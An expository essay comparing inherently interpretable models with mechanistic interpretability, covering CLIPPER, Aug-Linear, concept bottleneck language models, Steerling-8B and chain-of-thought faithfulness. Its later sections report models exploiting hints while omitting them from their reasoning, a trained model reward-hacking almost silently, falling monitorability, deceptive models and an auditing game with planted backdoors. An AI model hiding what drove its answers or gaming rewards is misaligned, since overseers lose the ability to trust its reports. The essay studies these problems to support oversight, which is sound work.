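Rudin's demand that sellers justify black boxes applies again when someone uses a general-purpose model for one narrow, high-stakes decision. Suppose a bank uses a language model to predict from loan applications whether each applicant will repay. The applications have meaningful columns, there is only one outcome to predict, and the bank can measure the model's error rate. Loan officers can also say what a readable reason looks like. The model's ability to do other tasks doesn't matter for this decision, and a regulator can reasonably ask how accurate a rule list or additive model would be on the same applications.

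People sometimes prefer a readable model even when the data are text and a language model is available. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) mentions an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. The investigators worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns for classifying messages, and anyone can read exactly what such a pattern matches. The agents could have classified the messages directly, but the investigators also found that agents could describe other agents' reasoning too charitably.

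### Language models that help build transparent ones

The METR investigators used a language model to build a readable classifier and then let the classifier do the work. Singh and colleagues had turned this idea into a general method, which appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2023. Their Aug-Linear model (Aug-GAM in the 2022 version) scores a text by adding up one number per phrase:

$$\text{score} = \beta + \sum_{i} w \cdot \phi(\text{phrase}_i).$$

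$\phi$ is the list of numbers a language model produces from the phrase alone, and $w$ is a list of weights that training fits to the labelled texts. Since $w \cdot \phi$ is always the same for a given phrase, the software calculates it once and stores it in a dictionary. "Not very good" might get −1.4. People can then classify texts without the language model, unless they want a number for a phrase that wasn't in the training data.

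The table shows accuracy on four text datasets, with phrase counts as the simple, readable alternative. BERT, the language model that supplied the lists of numbers, classifies the texts itself here after extra training on each dataset.

| Model | Financial news | Film reviews, set 1 | Film reviews, set 2 | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts | 85.0% | 75.0% | 82.8% | 89.0% |
| Aug-Linear | 92.8% | 81.6% | 86.9% | 89.5% |
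| BERT | 98.0% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Aug-Linear clearly beat phrase counts on three of the four sets. Singh and colleagues describe its gap to BERT as 4 to 6 points, but the gap is larger in terms of errors, with Aug-Linear making about one and a half times as many as BERT on the first set of film reviews and more than three times as many on financial news. Aug-Linear also beat GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, but GPT-J was given only instructions and was not trained on these texts.

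One can also combine the two models. When Aug-Linear classified the half of the texts it was most confident about and BERT classified the rest, average accuracy fell by only about half a point. But the people whose texts went to BERT would get no readable reason for the result.

Aug-Linear is decomposable but too big to simulate. Its dictionary for the second set of film reviews can have more than 100,000 phrases, but a ten-word sentence contains at most 27 phrases of one to three words. A reader can check the number for each of those phrases and add them up. It remains unclear why the language model led to a particular number, but the explanation of the prediction doesn't depend on that.

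Kumar and colleagues' program, CLIPPER, produces much smaller models. It has a language model write rules as short pieces of code, one at a time:

1. The program draws up to 100 labelled examples, favouring those that the existing rules handle badly.
2. The language model reads them and writes one rule, such as a combination of age and income.
3. The program tests the rule on all the training data and decides whether to keep it.
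4. It gives the rule a weight, adjusts the importance of the examples, and starts again.

If a rule covers positive examples with a total importance of $p$ and negative ones with a total of $q$, its weight is approximately

$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{q}.$$

For $p = 0.30$ and $q = 0.10$, the weight is 0.55. The program then multiplies the importance of the covered positive examples by $e^{-0.55} \approx 0.58$ and that of the covered negative ones by about 1.73. Both totals become 0.17, so repeating this rule would gain nothing. To classify a new case, the program starts with a fixed value and adds the weights of the rules that apply, without using a language model.

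On five text datasets for detecting spam or judging sentiment, CLIPPER had an average error of 16.4% with 750 training examples, compared with 26.0% for a conventional search for rules with the same kinds of conditions. On tabular data, the advantage was much smaller, 22.5% against 23.4% with 1,200 examples, when both methods were limited to samples of 100 examples. With 2,000 examples, a conventional search through all the data beat CLIPPER. The typical model had about 5 to 14 rules.

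Much of CLIPPER's advantage seems to come from what the language model already knows about the subject. When Kumar and colleagues replaced all the names in the tables with meaningless codes, average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. The language model may also have seen the public text datasets during training, but on a dataset whose labels appeared later, CLIPPER still did better than the conventional search, by 6.9% to 8.4%. These comparisons are with other readable models, so they don't show how much accuracy a black box would add.

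CLIPPER can also write rules that turn text into columns. Its rules for extracting values such as creatinine levels from patients' notes found 91% of them, and 96% of the values they returned were correct. A hospital could in principle use such columns in an ordinary point score, which would restore the premise that inputs have a meaning. Kumar and colleagues warn that they haven't validated the system for clinical use. A missing or wrong value would affect the score like any other data-entry error.

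In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) let coding agents invent new kinds of model for tabular data. The agents try to improve both accuracy and readability, with the language model GPT-4o standing in for a human reader. GPT-4o receives a printed description of a trained model and must answer questions such as what the model would predict for a given case.

One of the resulting models, HingeEBM, passed 71% of the tests that the researchers had held back, compared with 69% for ordinary linear regression and 17% for TabPFN, a black box. The researchers also ranked all the models by accuracy on 65 datasets, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). HingeEBM had an average rank of 0.19 and TabPFN 0.16, while the most readable existing models, including linear regression, averaged between 0.60 and 0.82. Ranks don't show how large the differences in error were.

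GPT-4o can answer questions about HingeEBM, but that doesn't show that a loan officer could. The coding agent also writes the code that prints the description, so someone still has to check that the printed text includes everything the model computes.

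## Language models with readable concepts or written reasoning

Aug-Linear and CLIPPER use a language model to build a readable model for one narrow prediction task. An interpretable general-purpose model would need readable reasons for any text it generates. Some researchers try to get these reasons from a layer of named concepts just before the output. Others rely on the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer.

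### Labelling concepts without people

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) converted ordinary pretrained language models into concept bottleneck models, starting with classifiers. For Yelp reviews, ChatGPT proposed 248 concepts, such as "overpriced", and assigned each one to either positive or negative reviews. A second model turned every concept and every review into a list of numbers, and the similarity between a review's list and a concept's list served as the review's label for that concept. Labeling 560,000 reviews this way took about 1.6 hours and didn't require anyone to read them.

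The similarity scores were often wrong, so the researchers corrected them using the reviews' own ratings. If a review was positive and a concept belonged to the negative class, they set that concept's score to zero. Accuracy on Yelp then rose from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above an ordinary model's 97.8%.

But the correction changes what the concepts mean. Suppose a customer writes that the lobster was overpriced but wonderful, and gives a good rating. The corrected label for "overpriced" is zero, although the review contains the word. So the model learns something closer to "overpriced, in a review that is negative overall". This is a form of leakage, and it may account for part of the gain in accuracy.

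An experiment by Sun and colleagues fits this suspicion. When they deleted the concept "overpriced" from the trained model, its classification of 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model found complaints about price in 79% of these reviews. For the other 564, either that model missed the complaint or the concept also represented other criticisms.

### A side path for fluent text

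Generating text is harder than classifying it, because no list of concepts contains everything a model needs to choose the next word. Knowing that a text is about sport doesn't settle whether "goal" or "coach" comes next. Sun and colleagues therefore gave their text generators a side path of unlabelled values. The score of each possible next token $y$ is

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_i w_{yi}\,c_i + \sum_j v_{yj}\,u_j,$$

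where the $c_i$ are concept values, the $u_j$ are side-path values, and $w$ and $v$ are learned weights.

If the side path also encodes the topic, the model can ignore the concepts. To prevent this, the researchers trained a small linear classifier to predict the concept from the side path alone, while training the side path to make those predictions as uncertain as possible, ideally 25% for each of four news topics. They discarded the classifier after training.

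They tested whether the concepts controlled the output by setting one concept to a high value and the others to zero. A separate classifier checked whether the generated text matched that concept. The table shows how often it matched, alongside the rate expected if the model produced every class equally often. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower is better.

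| Text | Chance | Match, plain side path | Match, concept information removed | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity, concept information removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50% | 57% | 82% | 84.7 | 116.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 50% | 69% | 95% | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| News | 25% | 52% | 85% | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 7% | 21% | 76% | 41.5 | 37.6 |

Removing concept information from the side path clearly made the concepts more effective. Perplexity on Yelp reviews was twice that of the ordinary model, though Sun and colleagues describe the two models' perplexity as similar. They argue that garbled text would score around 500, so the generated reviews were probably still fluent.

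They also built a chatbot with four concepts: harmless requests, harmful requests, harmless replies and toxic replies. It recognized harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and its replies matched the chosen setting, harmless or toxic, about 91% of the time. Whoever controls the setting can therefore also make the chatbot give toxic replies.

These generators used the datasets' own categories as concepts, so each had between two and 14 concepts. If one writes "the waiter ignored us", the concepts can explain why the sentence is negative but not why it mentions a waiter, because that came from the side path. The training also removes only what a linear classifier can detect, so a more complicated trace of the concept could remain.

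### Thirty-three thousand labelled concepts

Guide Labs used far more concepts in Steerling-8B, whose weights it released in February 2026. In June, the company published a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, and introduced a platform called Clarity. All figures below on Steerling-8B are the company's own.

Nobody had a concept list broad enough for general text, so the developers built one:

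1. A language model read 44 million short passages and tagged each with words or phrases for its topic, purpose and tone, which gave about 14 million different tags.
2. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, and the developers dropped about 17,000 that made little sense.
3. A language model named the remaining clusters and merged near-duplicates, which left over 33,000 concepts.
4. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts and labelled the whole training text, passage by passage.

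About 84% of the text in the main training run was web pages, or questions and answers that a model had written from those pages. The rest included research papers, mathematics, code and Wikipedia.

Nine annotators reviewed 100 of the concepts, seeing only the words most typical of each concept's passages. They judged 55% of the word lists recognizable and 17% incoherent. In separate ratings of possible names for 34 concepts, machine-generated names scored 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names people had written. These results support the quality of the concept list, but they don't test whether Steerling-8B uses a concept in the sense its name suggests, because the words came from labelled text and not from the model's computation.

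The labels were also rather loose. A language model checked the fourth step on new passages and rated the relevance of the assigned concepts at 2.9 out of 5 on average.

### What a share of contribution means

Steerling-8B splits the output of its large network into three parts just before choosing a token. One part is a weighted sum of labelled concepts. Another is a weighted sum of about 100,000 "discovered" concepts, which the model learned without labels. Whatever these sums fail to reproduce is the remainder. The last step is linear, so the score of every token is exactly

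$$\text{score} = K + U + R,$$

with contributions $K$ from labelled concepts, $U$ from discovered ones and $R$ from the remainder. The developers measure the share that passes through concepts as

$$\frac{|K|+|U|}{|K|+|U|+|R|}.$$

Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), puts this share at over 84% on text held back from training. The technical report gives 87.6% for the model after its last stage of general training.

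The remainder can be important for a particular token even when the share is high, because $K$ and $U$ can cancel. If $K = 6$, $U = -5$ and $R = 1$, the share is 11/12, or about 92%, but the remainder contributes half of the total score of 2.

Guide Labs also reports that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence than the share, since it measures what the model can still do. However, the developers decided against training a model without any remainder because the loss of capability was too large.

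The share also counts discovered concepts the same way as labelled ones. Training fits the discovered concepts to whatever the labelled ones leave unexplained, so they will account for much of the score whether or not they mean anything to a person. Someone has to name them afterwards, as with the features of any trained network. The discovered concepts must also overlap heavily, because all 100,000 are mixtures of the same 256 directions in the model's internal space.

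Even if $K$ made up the entire score, the explanation would cover only the last step, as in other bottleneck models. Suppose someone asks whether two drugs are safe together, and the model answers "No". The explanation might list "drug interactions" and "risk" as the main contributions. But the large network computed both values from the question, and the explanation doesn't show whether it drew on pharmacology or merely reacted to the word "safe".

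The developers call the model inherently interpretable only for particular questions, such as how much a concept added to a score, and do not claim that people can understand the whole model. They also treat a concept's effect and the accuracy of its name as separate claims. The linear last step guarantees that the concept's value had the stated effect, but leakage can make the name an inaccurate description of what that value encodes.

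A forum post about the *Steerling-8B* release objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts causing its decisions. Changing a concept's value does change the final scores, so the objection is wrong about those, but it is a reasonable worry about the earlier layers, which may have determined the answer before the concept layer represents it.

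### Steering as a test

If the concepts are named accurately, adding more of one should move the text towards the subject it names. Guide Labs tested this on 72 random concepts after the main training run. A language model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for the quality of the writing.

| Method | Concept present | Quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
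| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but it made the writing worse. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the developers steered the model, so they trained it to react to injected concepts. That training produced the results in the last row.

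That improvement helps anyone who wants to control the model, but it is weak evidence about the explanations. A model can learn to write about publishing when someone injects "publishing" and still rely on something else when it writes about publishing without the injection. The injection also begins inside the large network, before the concept layer, so the test doesn't isolate that layer's role.

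### Where the benchmark average comes from

Steerling-8B's lead over two older models, LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B, depends on one of the seven benchmarks, a set of school maths problems. The table shows the scores on that benchmark separately from each model's average on the other six, calculated from the scores the developers list.

| Model | All seven | School maths | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
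| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 44.4% | 52.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2% | 13.1% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 17.4% | 54.6% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0% | 48.7% | 61.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 67.5% | 67.3% |

When school maths is excluded, Steerling-8B scores one to two points below the two older models, 9 points below LLaMA 3 and about 14 below OLMo 2. Its maths score was 14.0% after the main training run and rose to 44.4% after further training on text with more maths and code. Its lead over the two older models when maths is included therefore probably reflects the choice of training text more than the design. The comparison also doesn't show that the concept layer caused its lower scores, since the other models had different data and more computation.

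### Reasoning in plain words

Chain of thought is the text a model writes before giving an answer. It seems to be the most natural kind of explanation, because it is in ordinary language and needs no concept list. It also doesn't reduce accuracy, since models usually solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps.

A language model's written reasoning is part of the input to its answer, because the model reads its own earlier tokens before it writes the next one. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes "340 + 68". If someone changes 68 to 78 and the model then answers 418 instead of 408, the model used the written step. Guide Labs therefore goes a little too far in treating written reasoning as one more post-hoc explanation on the grounds that training doesn't tie the written reasons to the computation that produces the answer.

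But the reasoning is only partly on the path to the output, for two reasons. The model still has access to the question when it answers, so information can pass from the question to the answer without appearing in the reasoning. This is a side path like the one in Sun and colleagues' generators, except that nobody has trained it to leave anything out. The model also chooses every word of the reasoning with a large unread network, so a sentence can influence the answer without revealing why the model wrote it.

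How much a model's written reasoning reveals about how it reached its answer should depend on the task. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute per token. For a long calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If it can answer in one step, the reasons it writes may have no effect on the answer.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning leaves out things that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

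Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models mentioned it less often on the harder of two question sets. This is some evidence against the idea that difficult questions force a model to write out the reasoning it uses, although a hint can let the model skip that reasoning however hard the question is.

Another experiment rewarded a model during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of six training environments it mentioned them in its written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

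These models are now old, but the problem hasn't simply faded as models improved. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that an observer was less able to detect misbehaviour from what the model wrote and did.

Written reasoning can still be useful evidence when it points to a problem. If a bank's model writes that it is refusing an applicant because of her neighbourhood, the bank has good reason to investigate. If the reasoning mentions only her debts, her neighbourhood may still have affected the decision. To check, the bank would have to change the neighbourhood in her file, run the model again several times, and see whether the decision changes.

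## Why alignment researchers mostly study trained models

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems, especially very capable ones, to do what people intend. Alignment researchers who want to understand models mostly practise mechanistic interpretability, which means trying to reverse-engineer the internal computation of a trained neural network. This is a post-hoc approach, the kind Rudin advises against for loans and parole. Unlike a bank, which can choose its credit model, alignment researchers mostly worry about models that somebody else has built or will build anyway.

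### The dangerous models are dense

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that people must understand the systems companies are actually building, because nobody can stop the technology from advancing. Borrowing a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah, he describes these systems as grown more than built. Developers choose the data and the general design but don't write the mechanisms that training produces.

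Amodei worries especially about models that learn to deceive people. Talking to such a model is an unreliable test, and he compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Researchers might detect the deception by examining the model's internal computation, but they would have to study that particular model, because they could not learn about it from a different one, even one that was perfectly transparent.

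If companies switched to transparent models, there would be less need to study dense ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reports that many attempts to train networks with readable activations have not performed competitively. A company that adopted a weaker model could lose its customers to competitors that didn't. Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries. He expects neither the US nor China to slow down if they reach very powerful AI at the same time, although a lead of a year or two might give interpretability time to catch up.

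This argument depends on incentives, so a law, an agreement between companies, or better transparent models could weaken it. Madsen and colleagues found that adding a concept layer lowered the performance of their experimental language models only a little. If the same were true of the largest models, competition would hardly justify leaving the layer out. But the network beneath the layer would still be dense, and someone would still have to study it.

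Studying a trained network also avoids the computation needed to train a new one. Amodei points out that academics can do much of this research without huge computing resources. The saving is less clear for a company that wants to interpret a whole frontier model. The most popular tools for finding a network's features are sparse autoencoders and their relatives. Researchers train one for each layer they want to interpret, and it typically has more parameters than the layer. Sharkey and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be important to develop models that are easy to decompose, so that developers don't have to spend computation on training and then more on decomposition.

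### Olah's position

Olah led interpretability research at OpenAI before he helped to found Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described his thinking in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can). Hubinger wrote it after long discussions with Olah but warned that everything in it was his own interpretation. It lists four uses for interpretability, in Olah's order of importance:

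- *Auditing*: developers examine a trained model before release, and train a new one if they find something dangerous.
- *Deliberate design*: developers use what they learn from existing models to build better ones.
- *Feedback on process*: training rewards a model for reaching its answers in the right way, as well as for the answers.
- *Microscopes*: people read a model's knowledge out of it and act on that knowledge themselves, instead of letting the model act.

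Olah's team practised auditing with a game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example to make it classify pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another had to use interpretability tools to work out what had changed, without looking at the network's mistakes.

Olah's disagreement with Rudin is partly about the order of work, since deliberate design comes second on the list. He wanted to first find out what networks learn and then use that knowledge to design models.

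According to Hubinger, Olah differed from many people in AI safety mainly in believing that very strong interpretability was possible. A compiler turns human-readable code into machine instructions, and Olah thought researchers could do the reverse with a network's weights. The resulting code might be as long as the kernel of the Linux operating system, but it would be faithful to the network and people could understand it.

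He also expected networks to become easier to read as they improved, at least up to about human level. Beyond that, he thought, their concepts might stay clear but become alien to people. On this view, weak networks are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need. Hubinger's example is that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is more interpretable than the older and weaker AlexNet. One comparison between two image models is weak evidence for a trend that is supposed to continue to AGI.

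### What training leaves in a network

Researchers came to believe that trained networks contain understandable structure after spending thousands of hours looking at individual units. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle. It gives seven kinds of evidence for this, including photographs that activate the units and artificial curves rotated step by step. In the most demanding test, the researchers used the original weights to work out how each curve unit combines simpler line and curve detectors from earlier layers. They then built their own version by setting the weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

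Other parts of the network were harder to interpret. One unit detects cars by looking for windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads this information over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it lets a network store more features than it has units. Another unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected units have five unrelated meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between meanings.

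In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah estimated that the largest circuit his team had carefully understood had 50,000 parameters. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. The largest language models already had hundreds of billions of parameters, millions of times as many. The curve detectors showed that reverse-engineering could work on a small part of a network, but not that it would be easier than building a readable model of the whole.

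### Concepts nobody would have listed

A concept bottleneck model contains the concepts its designers thought of. *Zoom In* describes a family of units that its researchers had not anticipated, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, blurry areas on the other. In hindsight their purpose was clear, because that contrast marks the edge of an object in a photograph with an unfocused background. A designer listing concepts for recognizing dogs would be unlikely to include it.

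Sharkey and colleagues give a stranger example, a small network that learned to add numbers the way hours add on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, a person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total was too large. The network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves or, equivalently, as positions on circles. On the same clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 7 is a turn of 210. Together they make 480 degrees, which is one full turn plus 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock. Searching the network for a "carry the one" step would have found nothing, and researchers understood its method only after analyzing its internals.

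In another of their examples, image models recognized fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. This example supports reverse-engineering less than it seems to, because a strict bottleneck with concepts such as "fins" and "scales" would at least stop the head from using fingers as a separate clue, though the "fins" value might still respond to them. Imposing concepts can therefore prevent some bad reasoning, but it can also exclude good reasoning that nobody has thought of, or give it a misleading name.

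Olah's remaining reason is curiosity, which has little to do with safety. He told 80,000 Hours that networks translate text and classify images in ways nobody knows how to program directly, and that biologists would fight to study an alien organism that could do the same. Sharkey and colleagues similarly hope that people can learn about protein folding from networks that predict protein structures. Such curiosity would justify studying dense networks even if nobody deployed them, but it doesn't justify deploying them.

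### Who paid for the research

Some of the field's growth probably has more to do with where its researchers worked than with these arguments. *Zoom In* came from six researchers at OpenAI, including Olah, who had previously worked at Google. When Amodei, Olah and others founded Anthropic, they made mechanistic interpretability a central part of its research. Companies like these own the weights of large dense models and employ people who know them well. They presumably have less reason to fund research that might suggest they should have built something else.

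Amodei also openly states a commercial motive. Anthropic plans to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations, and it invests in interpretability start-ups. Researchers had their own incentives. Hubinger reports that Olah expected plenty of easy early discoveries and founded the journal *Distill* partly so that people could get academic credit for this kind of work.

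But companies that sell AI didn't provide all the money. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, commissioned *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, whose authors come from universities and non-profits as well as from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI companies would also profit from a transparent model that performed as well as a dense one. Their interests are a reason to examine the arguments closely, but having those interests doesn't make the arguments wrong.

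### The case for building instead

In 2022, the AI safety researcher David Krueger complained that his field was excited about reverse-engineering trained networks and dismissive of building interpretable systems instead. He argued that success at reverse-engineering would undermine the case for doing it. If people could fully understand an advanced network, intelligent behaviour would have to follow principles simple enough for people to recognize, and it would be better to build a system from those principles than to extract them from a network. If there are no such principles, he argued, reverse-engineering won't produce safe and competitive systems either.

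Krueger compared the choice to needing safe transport and having a broken car and a healthy elephant. One can replace the car's bad parts or tinker with the elephant until it behaves predictably. The car stood for an approach he associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people build AI from separate modules, explicit probabilities and formal proofs. Krueger admitted the argument was hand-wavy and accepted mechanistic interpretability as one safeguard among several. In a follow-up, he described the two approaches as work towards the same goal from opposite ends. Deep learning produces advanced systems that people don't understand well, while careful engineering produces less advanced systems that people understand.

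Koen Holtman compared a deep network to a program written by an amateur who knows nothing about the subject and keeps adjusting the code until it passes every test. Such a program may be very hard to interpret, and it could fail spectacularly on an input that the tests left out. He wrote that engineers who have to prove software is safe gave up long ago on trying to do so for code like that, and instead design programs from the start so that a proof is possible.

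Engineers who reject bad code can usually write a replacement, but Olah's point was that nobody can write a program by hand that translates as well as a network does. Holtman's comparison still works as an argument against giving such a network control of anything dangerous, but it is weaker as an argument that people could build something equally capable another way.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, rejected Krueger's inference that people who understand a system can build it. He argued that a network might consist of pieces that people could identify and understand, even if they could never have invented those pieces or worked out how to fit them together. Similarly, checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is much quicker than finding those factors from the product. Krueger replied that people still have to find the pieces and know when they have found the right ones.

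Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, objected for a different reason, arguing that interpretability can be useful long before anyone understands a whole model. In his view, researchers can get some evidence about whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger suspected that they might need to know this. The disagreement matters more when the goal is to guarantee that there are no lies than when it is to catch some of them, because a guarantee also has to cover the parts of the model that nobody understands.

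### What a label is worth

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, denied that Krueger had a car. He thought people didn't yet know the mechanics needed to build an engine and should study the elephant to learn them. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he had already disputed the idea that hand-built models are more readable. His example is a small diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand, but the mathematics never uses the words, so replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings wouldn't change the model's results.

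Wentworth sees interpretability as the problem of connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. A part named "tree" may not track trees, and checking this is as hard in a diagram as in a neural network. He even sees an advantage in deep learning, because units without names don't give anyone a false sense of understanding.

The argument is strong against a concept bottleneck, where "bone spur" is a name for whatever the backbone has learned to output, but weak against a model for structured data. Renaming "prior offences" to "x7" would also make the rule list that CORELS found for rearrests unreadable. But a clerk filled in that column by a procedure that other people can look up and repeat, so the label had a meaning before anyone trained a model.

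A commenter on Wentworth's post found its title too strong, because a model with five unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to understand than one with 5,000. But having a trillion parameters instead of a quadrillion would hardly help anyone. Another reader pointed out that people who build a probabilistic model at least know which procedure it uses to draw conclusions, while learning the same about a neural network would be a major discovery. Wentworth partly accepted this point.

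### Is human comprehension the limit on both routes?

Krueger suspected that both routes run into the same obstacle: people can't take in a full explanation of a very complex system. He seems to be right about the length of the explanation. A system that stores ten million unrelated facts needs a long description whether people wrote the facts down or training put them there. One reader couldn't take in Olah's imagined code the size of an operating system, or a hand-built program of the same length.

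Reaching that explanation takes different work, however. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse-engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Engineers who write a program have already split it into parts and usually know what each part is for. They still have to test that understanding, since a variable called "total paid" may leave out refunds.

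Designers can also limit how the parts interact. If a thousand parts can all affect one another, there are 499,500 pairs to check. If each part can exchange information with at most five others, there are no more than 2,500. Someone who reverse-engineers a dense network may also be able to ignore most of its interactions, but only after showing that they don't matter.

These advantages depend on people writing the parts by hand. Nobody could write ten million facts and all the skills of a language model that way, so an engineered rival would probably have to learn most of its contents from data. The design could still keep the learned parts separate, but they would be unlabeled, like the 100,000 discovered concepts in Steerling-8B, and someone would have to work out what they meant. Engineering therefore seems to help people understand how a system fits together, but helps much less with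 understanding what its learned parts mean.

### Training networks to be easier to study

If that is right, it makes sense to combine the two approaches, and the people who reverse-engineer networks have been moving in that direction. Even *Zoom In* suggested that researchers might train networks whose units don't have several meanings. Sharkey and colleagues write that it may not be optimal to train a model only for performance and interpret it afterwards. Their alternatives include allowing fewer units to be active at once, setting most weights to zero, and encouraging separate modules. Developers could also apply such constraints while fine-tuning an existing model, instead of training a new one from scratch. So far, they report, superposition has often remained after attempts to train it away.

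In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI with as few as one in a thousand weights nonzero. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark, were about one-sixteenth the size of those in comparable dense models. They think such models are too inefficient ever to reach frontier capabilities, so they have also begun to train sparse models whose activations translate into those of an existing dense model. People could then study the dense model through the sparse one, which would be both a transparent model and a post-hoc explanation of the dense model.

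Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them during training. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) gives the example of texts that do basic maths in pirate slang, which would ordinarily teach a model both the maths and the slang. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to split the change that training would make into named features, so that developers can keep the maths and reject the slang. Deleting the slang features doesn't work, because the model still learns the slang in another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem, but the essay reports no measurements for them.

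Goodfire calls this "intentional design" and stresses that it doesn't want to write networks by hand or build in human rules of thumb. The network still learns its own features, but people influence which ones it keeps. This partly answers the worry that imposed concepts would leave out what a network could have discovered. The approach also depends on naming the features accurately, which is the problem Wentworth described.

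Using interpretability in training could make it less reliable for auditing. Suppose a model has 1,000 bad habits, a tool detects 900 of them, and training removes those. An independent audit tool that also detects 90% would find 90 of the remaining 100, but one that misses the same habits as the first tool would find none, and the model would look safe. Goodfire proposes using different tools for training and auditing, but acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts. It is more hopeful about AI agents that investigate other models, though it describes all the proposed solutions as hypothetical for now.

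## Does the faithfulness objection apply to mechanistic interpretability?

Rudin distrusts surrogates because a simpler copy of a black box can match its predictions for different reasons. The main tools of mechanistic interpretability also copy parts of the network, so her objection seems to apply to them. But researchers who have the network's weights can test an explanation in ways that LIME and SHAP don't provide.

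### Changing one step of the calculation

LIME and SHAP change a model's inputs and record its outputs. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers also record the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on, and can overwrite some of them partway through a calculation. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, gave an example of one such method, activation patching, in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. Researchers ask a model which sport Babe Ruth played, but in one part of the network they substitute the activations from the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries the relevant knowledge.

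Patching can test a claim about a single step. Changing the name in the question would also change the answer, but it would alter every later step at once.

An intervention can change a model's answers as intended and still mislead researchers about what it changed inside the model. Nanda describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also gave train directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the stored fact. But later work found that if someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, such a model may also answer Rome. The edit had apparently added a signal for Rome so strong that it overrode everything else, and the original fact could still have been there.

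### What a sparse autoencoder leaves over

Patching can locate information without revealing how the network represents it. Individual units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for more meaningful parts. If $x$ is the list of activations at one point in the network, a typical autoencoder calculates

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{out}}\,f, \qquad x = \hat x + e.$$

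Here $f$ holds one value for each of many features. ReLU turns negative values into zero, and training penalizes active features, so only a few are active at a time. Each feature has a fixed direction, which is a list of numbers as long as $x$. The reconstruction $\hat x$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. The error $e$ is the part of $x$ that this sum does not reproduce.

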